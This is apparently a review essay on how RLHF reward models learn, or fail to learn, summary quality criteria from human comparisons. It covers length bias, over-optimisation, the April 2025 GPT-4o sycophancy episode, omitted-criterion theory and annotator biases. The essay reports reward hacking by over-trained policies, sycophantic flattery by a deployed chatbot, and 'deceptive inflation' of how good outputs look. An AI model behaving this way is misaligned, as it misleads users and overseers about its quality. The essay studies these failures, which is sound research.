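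Longer summaries also scored higher when the researchers tried the models on news. The larger model's summaries averaged 175 characters and scored 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality, while the first three sentences of the article averaged 475 characters and scored 6.23. Among the larger model's summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher.

### Probing the reward model

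Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward models directly, with pairs in which one summary should clearly score higher. The most realistic of these tests used the edits described earlier, in which annotators improved existing summaries. For edits that shortened the summary, the main text has the figures given earlier, 62.6% for the larger reward model and 76.4% for people. A table in the appendix has 66.0% and 76.2% instead, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The model was at least ten points behind people in both sets of figures. For edits that lengthened the summary, the appendix table has 89.2% for the model and 88.6% for people, so the model's problem was specific to shortening.

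Some small edits for accuracy had a large effect on the score. One summary described a crush on a girl and ended by saying "I don't like her". When an annotator changed this to "I still like her", the score rose by 0.64, which means a predicted chance of about 65% that the corrected version would be preferred. Another summary described a friend who had smashed the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula, and ended with the loss of a good friend. When an annotator changed "friend" to "phone", the score fell by 0.64.

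Other pairs were artificial. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model scored the better summary higher.

| Better summary | Worse summary | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the post | Title of another post from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
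| Author's summary of an embarrassing story | The same summary with "What should I do?" added | 34.3% | 74.5% |

Both models could easily tell whether a title belonged to the post, a basic test of relevance. They did much worse on non-redundancy. The larger model scored a title written twice above the same title written once about four times in ten, although no annotator following the instructions would prefer the repetition. This is probably because few summaries in the training pairs repeated a whole sentence. The bias towards length would have made the problem worse.

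The stories in the last row came from a forum where people describe embarrassing things they have done, without asking for advice. The smaller model still scored the version with the added question higher about two times in three. This error may come from the "purpose" criterion, under which a summary should include a request for advice if the post does. The model may have learned to reward the question even when the post didn't include one.

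This explanation is an inference that Stiennon and colleagues don't make. About two thirds of the posts in their dataset are about relationships, and many of those ask for advice. Annotators who cared only about coverage would also have preferred summaries that included the request. The added question also makes the summary longer, so the bias towards length could have contributed.

The two reward models trained on the same choices, but the larger one scored the summary without the question higher about three times in four. The labels must therefore have contained enough information to avoid most of the smaller model's errors, and rewriting the criterion might not have been the best remedy. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on the repeated title, so a bigger model can evidently learn some criteria better and others less well from the same labels.

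### Training too hard against the reward

Gaps like these matter more as the policy moves further from its starting point. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty in steps, using an earlier version of the smaller reward model, annotators' preference for the summaries first rose, then fell. By the end, the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that annotators liked less. The best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written ones.

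The researchers published examples from a policy whose divergence from the imitation model was about 250, compared with 14 for their larger final model. In one post, a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The rest contained a complaint about the effect on his fitness, profanity, and a final "pls". The other examples follow much the same template, and several end with "pls halp".

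Stiennon and colleagues noted that these summaries were long and poor but still conveyed the rough gist of the posts, so some coverage had survived. Readability had collapsed, and accuracy had suffered, since the man had not been stubbornly postponing anything. The pleas for help resemble the added "What should I do?", and at least two of them appear where the post author's own summary made no request. But the smaller reward model's bias toward questions is only one possible cause.

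Different criteria might not have prevented this. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar decline when they selected summaries by ROUGE, which involves no annotators. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selecting by the reward model, and the best summaries it yielded were worse.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's third case involved a deployed chatbot and feedback with no written criteria. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

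OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-up is an overall judgement that the user makes without instructions and without having to compare the answer with another one. The user may also have no way of knowing whether the answer was right.

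OpenAI's early assessment was that the update had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A criterion can lose its effect this way without anyone removing it. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal does the opposite. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it trails by 0.2. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but it describes an effect in the same direction.

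The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company's process for approving a release didn't include a test for it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

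Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that engineers had produced many candidate versions, and that one known internally as HH did best in trials. Four employees told reporters that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If these accounts are right, people at the company had identified the missing criterion before the release, but the company gave it less weight than users' preferences.

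It is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed. The same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher training data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It has not published a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem more generally to too much attention to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, one of the researchers on the 2020 summarisation project, wrote in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

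According to its GPT-5 documentation, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, OpenAI later scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a separate reward signal in training.

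## Theory: what one score can learn from judgements on several criteria

A made-up example can isolate the effect of a single criterion, which OpenAI's accounts can't do. Suppose an annotator rates two summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria and counts every point equally.

| Criterion | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 5 | 4 |
| Readability | 3 | 5 |
| Non-redundancy | 4 | 5 |
| Total without accuracy | 12 | 14 |
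| Accuracy | 5 | 2 |
| Total with accuracy | 17 | 16 |

If one point of the total is one unit of score in the Bradley-Terry model, then without accuracy B leads by 2 and the annotator picks B with probability sigmoid(2), or 88%. With accuracy included, A leads by 1 and the annotator picks A with probability sigmoid(1), or 73%. Adding this one criterion raises the probability that the annotator picks A from 12% to 73%.

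The new criterion's weight also matters. If accuracy has weight w, A's lead is 3w − 2, so the annotator is more likely to choose A only when w is above two thirds. With a weight of 0.5, the annotator still picks B 62% of the time. The annotator also has to notice the errors. An annotator who misses them and gives B 5 for accuracy will prefer B by 19 to 17, the same margin as when accuracy wasn't in the rubric.

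### When choices reveal the weights

To generalise the example, we can write an annotator's utility for a summary x as a weighted sum:

u(x) = w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + … + wₖzₖ(x)

Here the z's are the summary's ratings on k criteria and the w's are the weights. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) describes this as a common assumption in the theory of RLHF. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if P is the probability that the annotator picks A over B, then

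log[P / (1 − P)] = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

where each d is A's rating on a criterion minus B's.

Each pair with a known P gives one equation for the weights. If A is one point more readable than B but otherwise equal, and the annotator picks A 73% of the time, readability has a weight of 1. If one summary in another pair is a point more readable, the other is a point more accurate, and the annotator picks each half the time, accuracy also has a weight of 1. Finding the weights of four criteria takes four pairs, and no pair's differences can be a linear combination of the differences in the others.

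Choices between summaries reveal only the differences between their scores. Those differences are enough for a policy, which only has to choose among summaries of the same text. But *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited.

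With several criteria, the main risk is that the training pairs don't vary in the right ways. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out sufficient conditions for a reward model to predict choices between texts it hasn't seen. The conditions require that the features the model uses include everything that influences the choices, and that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data.

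The estimated weight of a criterion is imprecise when few pairs of summaries differ on it. Suppose annotators are close to evenly split on 10,000 pairs, and accuracy varies independently of the other criteria. The standard error of accuracy's estimated weight is about 2/√m, where m is the number of pairs in which the summaries differ by one point of accuracy. If half the pairs differ, the standard error is about 0.03. If only 1% do, it is 0.2, and a true weight of 0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero. So as policies make fewer errors, new comparisons between their summaries may contain less information about how much annotators mind an error.

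When two criteria always change together, more data of the same kind won't show which one annotators value. Suppose each extra point of coverage always comes with ten more words. An annotator who values coverage at 1 per point and ignores length will make the same choices as one who values each word at 0.1 and ignores coverage. Adding 20 empty words to a summary would not change its value to the first annotator but would raise it by 2 for the second. The training pairs contain no such padded summary, so a reward model can't learn from them which annotator made the choices.

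Real criteria are seldom so perfectly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and conciseness, since answers that are both complete and short are rare. They also tested how much a partial correlation matters, using UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that an AI model had rated for truthfulness and for following instructions. They computed the preference labels by weighting truthfulness 1/4 and instruction-following 3/4, then trained reward models on the text and the labels, without the ratings. The table gives the share of unseen pairs on which these models picked the right answer.

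| Correlation between the two ratings in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Test pairs with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs fell by less than 2 points, so a test on them would hardly have shown a problem. It fell by almost 7 points on pairs where the answer rated higher for truthfulness tended to be rated lower for following instructions. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback collection is 0.63, so the third column is realistic for that data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the fall to a shortage of informative pairs, since no two ratings were perfectly correlated. They recommend deliberately varying features when collecting comparisons, which could mean comparing summaries that differ in length but cover the same points.

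The weighted sum is a simplification because it assumes that an extra point on a criterion is always worth the same. A summary can be too short as well as too long, and the best length depends on the task. Some annotators may also reject any summary with a false date, however good the rest of it is. A neural reward model can learn rules like these because it isn't limited to weighted sums, but it still needs pairs in which the criteria favour different summaries.

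### Where the weight of a missing criterion goes

Suppose annotators do care about accuracy, but the reward model can't detect errors. The choices still depend on accuracy, so the model will fit them with whatever it can detect that tends to go with accuracy. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the model detects a feature f but not accuracy, the weight it gives f is roughly

fitted weight of f = true weight of f + δ × (true weight of accuracy)

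where δ is the average change in accuracy that goes with one more unit of f. This is exact for ordinary linear regression. In a Bradley-Terry fit the missing criterion also acts as noise, which usually shrinks the other weights somewhat.

Suppose annotators give accuracy a weight of 1 and don't care about copying, but summaries with one more copied sentence are on average half a point more accurate. The model will give each copied sentence a weight of about 0.5. Conversely, if fuller summaries contain more errors, the model will undervalue coverage.

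If annotators ignore accuracy because their instructions omit it, their judgements give it no weight for the reward model to learn. The policy's summaries may still become more accurate for a while if the summaries annotators prefer for other reasons also happen to be more accurate. The omission can therefore look harmless in early tests, when the policy's summaries still resemble the training data.

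A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can fail. A model has three possible outputs, and the reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature.

| Output | Probability before training | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

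The reward correctly ranks the two common outputs but gives the highest score to output 3, which is rare and bad. How much harm this does depends on the KL penalty. By the formula given earlier for the optimal policy, average quality rises from 0.74 before training to 0.86 with a β of 0.05, because the penalty holds output 3 to about 5% of the probability. With a β of 0.005, output 3 takes 69% of the probability and average quality falls to 0.55. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they weakened the penalty.

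### Optimising a reward that omits something

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising an incomplete reward leaves people worse off. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A machine maximises a reward that depends on only some of the attributes.

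Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only the first two in the reward, because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimizes this reward, the combined value of all four rises at first, then falls below where it started.

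Suppose the same limit applies to the four criteria for a summary, and a policy starts with 4 each for relevance, readability and non-redundancy, and 7 for accuracy, for a total of 19. If the reward omits accuracy, the policy can increase its reward by shifting effort from accuracy to the other three. The total is highest, at 20, when all four scores are 5. But the reward keeps rising until the first three scores reach about 5.8 each and accuracy falls to 0, its minimum, which brings the total down to 17.3.

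The reason is simple. As long as any resources go to an omitted attribute, moving them to a rewarded one will raise the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at all, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility ends up below any level one cares to name:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact set.) Diminishing returns on each attribute are one way this can come about.
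- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.
- The reward must stay fixed, and the machine must optimise it to the limit.

These conditions fit summaries only in part. A length limit does make some criteria compete, since a sentence about late fees takes space from one about the roof. But accuracy often takes no extra space. "3 March" is no longer than "10 March", so training won't favour the wrong date unless something the policy is rewarded for makes errors more likely. Accuracy does compete with brevity when a summary needs a qualification, such as that the council only "expects" the work to take six weeks. There is also a limit to how bad a single summary can be, and developers stop training well before the reward reaches its maximum. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a weaker result by Wang and Huang that seems closer to the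 case of summaries: an agent that optimises a limited set of measures will under-invest in the qualities they leave out.

One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to prevent the machine from changing any attribute that the reward omits, so that every gain in reward is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when nobody has a list of those attributes. The KL penalty is a crude version of this remedy, because it limits every kind of change.

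The other remedy is to revise the reward during training. At each step, people choose to reward the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources those attributes use, let the machine make a limited change, and then choose the attributes again. This guarantees improvement up to a point, provided that the steps are small and the machine doesn't waste resources. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but requires the assumptions of both. OpenAI did something similar, more informally, when it told annotators in 2021 to treat length as a budget, after its 2020 models had learned to write as much as they could.

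One objection is that a reward can be wrong even if it omits nothing. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) credit this point to Neth in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, and study rewards that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rate. Suppose readers value a summary at 2 × accuracy + coverage, and the reward is accuracy + 2 × coverage. One available summary scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for coverage, and another scores 1 and 5. Readers value them at 12 and 7, but the reward gives them 9 and 11, so the policy learns to write the worse one.

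Cross and colleagues prove that if a state can't be improved on one attribute without getting worse on another, some reward of this kind leads to it, however little people value that state. As they point out, the proof shows that such a reward is possible, but not how likely training is to produce it. Still, the result fits the published instructions for summaries better than a complete omission does, since most of them mention accuracy without giving it a numerical weight.

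*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy reward, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that even a very simple proxy can be better than nothing if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Summarisation models trained with a KL penalty are much closer to the second case.

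### Annotators who apply different criteria

So far we have assumed one annotator with one set of weights. A real dataset combines the choices of many people, who may weigh the criteria differently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion he or she applied.

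They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks the options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating another option. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any option any score.

Of the original library summaries, A has better coverage but a false reopening date, and B is accurate but leaves more out. A third summary, C, reads only "The Mill Street library will close on 3 March." Suppose 60% of annotators judge by coverage and rank them A, B, C, while the other 40% put accuracy first and rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer each summary to each of the others, and the sum of those shares for each summary. The sums put the summaries in the same order as the average.

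| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the highest Borda score, so the reward model gives B the highest reward. Fitting the Bradley-Terry scores to these shares puts B about 0.31 points ahead of A. The model thus predicts that 58% of annotators will pick B over A, but only 40% do. No set of scores can match all three comparisons.

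C affects the result even though nobody ranks it first. Without C in the data, the model would learn from the direct comparison alone and score A higher. A would also score higher if annotators compared A with B much more often than they compared either with C. So the choice of summaries to compare can determine which criterion prevails, even if the instructions and the annotators stay the same.

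*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same structure, in which five people choose among colours, and treats the outcome as counter-intuitive. It proposes a different voting rule, maximal lotteries, which always selects an option that beats every rival by majority when there is one. In the library case, that option would be A, which has the false date. The Borda result seems better to me here, because every annotator ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a general tendency of the Borda count to favour consensus and smooth over sharp disagreement.

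Smoothing can also hide how strongly people feel. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, an option wins 60% of the choices against each rival and is worth 6 on average, but the reward model gives a higher score to one worth 2.8. They also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. Suppose one summary is worth 0 to everyone. A second is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If the values were instead 1 and −3, the average would be −1, but the annotators would still split evenly between the two summaries.

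That proof assumes that annotators always pick the summary they value more. If each annotator's choices instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, they make more mistakes when the difference is small, so strength of feeling does affect the totals. They would pick the second summary 61% of the time in the first case and 39% in the second. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses an assumption of this kind to prove a limit on how bad the Borda winner can be. By its formula, if annotators pick the best possible option over the worst possible one 73% of the time, the Borda winner has at least 85% of the highest achievable average utility. If they do so 99% of the time, the guarantee falls to roughly a sixth of that maximum. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model does rank options by average utility if disagreements are independent and have the same distribution for every option.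 That condition may hold for small differences in taste, but it wouldn't hold for a summary with an error that only some annotators mind.

Comparisons of summaries also don't fully meet the conditions of the Borda theorem. Annotators see only a few of the possible summaries of each post, and the reward model has to generalise from one post to another. We should therefore expect real scores to match Borda counts only approximately.

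Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a public Anthropic dataset of chatbot answers, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then checked 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

| Choices used for training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with choices for helpfulness |
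|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The researchers had to alter the data to get this result. Most prompts in the original harmlessness set were attempts to elicit bad behaviour, so the reward model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. Mixed criteria are therefore less of a problem if the input indicates which one the annotator used. A project that told annotators to judge news articles and Reddit posts by different criteria might get a reward model that applies the right criteria to each.

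But a model that switches between criteria may not apply them correctly to a new type of prompt. In a related experiment on the same dataset, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar specified which criterion their reward models should apply. When each criterion had appeared in training with only one type of prompt, the models were right less than 55% of the time on the other type, little better than chance.

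Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score with a range of possible scores. An option that annotators disagree about gets a wide range. Developers can then use the low end of each range as the reward, which penalises disputed options. In the chatbot test, this cut the share of harmful answers that scored higher than the alternative to 20.3% with one version of the method and 13.4% with another, while agreement with the choices made for helpfulness fell by only about 2 points. For the library summaries, this approach would favour B over A, but it would also penalise a good summary that half the annotators disliked for a bad reason.

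Asking annotators to choose from more than two options may also help. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that comparisons of two options can't reveal which preferences are correlated, but that choices of the best of three can. OpenAI's 2019 annotators chose the best of four, so their answers may have contained information about these correlations that the two-way comparisons of 2020 did not.

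### Annotators who see only part of what they judge

An annotator can care about accuracy but be unable to judge it, as was probably true of the crowd workers whose ratings Böhm and colleagues used. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what RLHF learns in such cases. They assume that annotators form beliefs about what they can't see and choose the option with the higher expected value under those beliefs. The reward model then learns how good each option looks to annotators, and the policy learns to produce outputs that look good to them.

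Suppose a summary of the library notice gives an exact reopening date. The date adds 1 to the summary's value if it is right and subtracts 3 if it is wrong. An annotator who doesn't check the date, but believes that 90% of such dates are right, will treat it as worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. The reward for including a date is then positive whether or not the date is true. If the policy guesses its dates and gets half of them right, each date lowers a summary's value by 1 on average.

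Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better than it should because annotators overestimate it more. The term doesn't require intent to deceive. They also describe the opposite fault, overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices real value to keep annotators from underestimating it. In their example, a program installs software correctly but proves it by printing a long log that the user would rather not read. Copying whole sentences from an article may be similar, if they reassure a hurried annotator but take space from something more useful.

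Their theorem shows that when no policy both looks best and is best, the policy that looks best must have at least one of these two faults. The result also applies to DPO. It assumes unlimited comparisons, and that what annotators see is fully determined by what happened.

More careful modelling solves only part of the problem. Suppose the developers know exactly what the annotator believes about dates. From the annotator's choices, they can work out that 0.9 × (value of a right date) + 0.1 × (value of a wrong date) = 0.6. Values of 1 and −3 satisfy this equation, but so do 0.6 and 0.6, which would mean that errors don't matter, and 0.5 and 1.5, which would make a wrong date better than a right one. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the choices leave undetermined. In some of their other examples there is no ambiguity, and the choices are enough to recover the true values.

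In an experiment with small simulated agents that installed software, ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of the four cases. A corrected version that included the annotator's beliefs in training found it in three, once by luck. When there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the annotator's beliefs provably causes only a small error in the inferred values.

The theory fits summaries well when annotators never see the source. When they can see it, as in OpenAI's Reddit projects, what they miss depends on their time and attention, which vary from pair to pair. Real annotators also don't calculate expected values, which Lang and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. If annotators knew exactly how often the policy's dates were wrong, and reasoned perfectly, the gap between how good a summary looks and how good it is would close. But the policy changes during training, so even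 a correct belief about its error rate would soon be out of date.

Lang and colleagues suggest mixing many cheap judgements with some expensive ones in which annotators see everything. For summaries, this could mean paying some annotators to check every statement against the source. Those annotators could tell a wrong date from a right one, so their choices would show how much they mind the error.

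## Experiments on annotators: do they judge what the criteria say?

The seven annotators who split over the wedding-dress summaries may all have understood OpenAI's instructions. The instructions asked for both the essence of the post and accuracy, and neither summary offered both. The result was bound to be close because Stiennon and colleagues took the pair from comparisons in which each summary had won at least 40% of the votes.

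An annotator can face a similar choice within one criterion. The researchers also published a randomly drawn pair of summaries about a vet's assistant whose dogs had fleas. The drug Comfortis was the only treatment that had worked, but one summary lists it among those that fleas are becoming resistant to. In the other summary, nothing has worked. An annotator judging only accuracy still has to decide which mistake is worse.

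A single choice doesn't show why the annotator made it, so several groups of researchers have collected judgements on separate criteria, or changed the text or the question while keeping the rest the same.

### Which errors lower an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowd workers judge 900 texts. These were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly by four language models. One group of annotators marked whether each text had any of ten faults:

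- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims to do or be something a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- the wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- inconsistency with the request
- self-contradiction

A request for a summary includes the article, so a summary that is inconsistent with the request is inaccurate in the sense used so far. A factual error is a false statement about the world, whether or not the article supports it.

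A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted

overall score = baseline − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

where each e is 1 if the first group had marked that error and 0 if not. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency also lowered the score, but by much less, and four of the ten errors had no weight.

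The four zero weights are weak evidence because the researchers used lasso regression, which shrinks every weight towards zero and has the strongest effect on rare errors. In the usual form of the method, and with their setting, an error found in 1% of texts would have to lower the score by about a full point to get a nonzero weight. The four errors with zero weight were also the rarest. But rarity can't explain the low weight of factual errors, which annotators marked in about 6% of texts, compared with about 2% for refusals.

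It is less clear why factual errors counted for so little. The researchers told the annotators who marked errors to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but gave no such instruction to those who scored overall quality. The scorers may have missed the errors or not minded them.

Even the annotators who were looking for factual errors found them hard to judge. Their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Several measures use this scale, and their values aren't strictly comparable. Most texts had no marked errors, so much of this agreement was about texts in which annotators found nothing wrong.

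### The halo effect

To check that annotators were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer that the same model had written to a different request. Annotators rated the swapped answer lower more than 97% of the time. They correctly marked it as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request more often, but they also marked it as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. Moving an answer to a different request can't introduce either of those errors, and the instructions had told annotators to judge factual errors regardless of the request.

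Psychologists call this mistake the halo effect, in which a general impression of something affects how people judge its separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues don't use the term, but they suspect that annotators decided early on that an answer was bad and then assumed that it contained errors. Annotators rated the misplaced answers no worse for repetition, refusal or formatting. Those faults are easy to see at a glance, so a general impression has less influence on how annotators judge them. A more charitable explanation is that some annotators took "factually incorrect" to include being the wrong answer to the question.

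A second experiment tested whether a confident tone could have a similar effect. The researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to write cautiously, authoritatively, simply or in complex language. Crowd workers judged 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 of them for each type of error. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd workers / researchers | Inconsistency: crowd workers / researchers |
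|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 15.2% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% / 24.6% | 2.6% / 19.3% |

The researchers counted the most factual errors in the authoritative answers, where the crowd workers counted the fewest. Each of the researchers' figures is based on at most 60 answers, so the differences between those figures could be chance, and the researchers acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. But the gap between the two counts is too large to dismiss for those reasons, since crowd workers marked less than a tenth as many factual errors in the authoritative answers as the researchers did.

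In the library pair, summary A is both more assertive and wrong, because it states as fact what the council only expects. An annotator who trusts confident sentences will trust A more.

Answers that seemed more assertive to one group of annotators tended to get higher overall scores from another group, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between complex language and overall score was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply seem assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on preferences, was more assertive than other models whose answers got the same scores. They treat this as preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

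The crowd workers in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) also seem to have had trouble keeping the criteria apart. Five crowd workers and three experts rated the same 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (accuracy), fluency and relevance, under the same instructions. The experts had all written papers or a thesis on summarisation. The correlation between the two groups' average scores for each summary was close to zero.

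Two summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace show how the experts' ratings differed from the crowd workers'. One summary was accurate but included the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The other summary said the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and 4.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.4 for both.

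The disagreement among crowd workers also looked much the same on all four criteria. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the overall quality of a summary may have biased the separate scores. The crowd workers' agreement with each other was 0.49, slightly higher than the experts' 0.41 in their first round, so they weren't just answering at random. People can agree with each other fairly well without applying the criterion they were given.

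Later researchers have had similar trouble with these four criteria. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, found agreement of about zero when using them. Its annotators struggled to tell the criteria apart, so the study kept only coherence and consistency. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reanalysed SummEval's relevance scores and found that the experts ranked the summarisation systems much more consistently than the crowd workers did.

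If annotators' general impression of a summary influences their ratings on each criterion (a halo effect), collecting separate ratings instead of a single choice solves only part of the problem. A developer who trains one reward model on accuracy ratings and another on readability ratings may end up with two models that both predict general impression.

### Changing the question

Annotators' answers also depend on the form of the question. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, tested this on coherence and repetition, which people can judge without reading the article. For each of 100 news articles, crowd workers either rated five summaries from 1 to 7 or ranked them from best to worst.

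Rankings were more reliable than ratings for coherence, with agreement of 0.43 compared with 0.22. For repetition, ratings were more reliable, with agreement of 0.27 compared with 0.18 for rankings. Most summaries scored the full 7 on repetition, meaning they had none, but the ranking task didn't allow ties, and some annotators complained that there was little to rank. Annotators can face the same difficulty when they have to choose between two summaries to train a reward model.

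Low agreement on individual summaries had little effect on the averages. When Steen and Markert split their data into halves with no annotators or articles in common, the average scores of the five sources of summaries correlated between the halves at 0.91 or higher. Averaging over many judgements mostly cancels out random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a preference that annotators share, such as one for confident or long texts.

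In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) looked for shared preferences of this kind. Crowd workers judged news summaries from 12 systems in four ways. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a system's average score and the average length of its summaries.

| Task | Agreement | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the summary without seeing the article | 0.35 | 0.83 |
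| Read the article and rate how well the summary covers the important content | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Rate how closely the content matches a human-written summary | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| Check the summary for single facts from a human-written one | 0.76 | −0.30 |

The scores from the first two tasks had a correlation of 0.93. Annotators therefore ranked the systems almost the same way whether or not they had read the article, even though they were supposed to judge how well the summaries covered it.

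One innocent explanation is that summaries that look informative often are. The fact-checking task is some evidence against this, because its scores were almost unrelated to the coverage ratings (−0.09). But that task treats the human-written summary as the standard, and Stiennon and colleagues had found that such summaries of news often omit key points. The score also penalises summaries longer than the human-written one, which helps explain why it didn't favour length.

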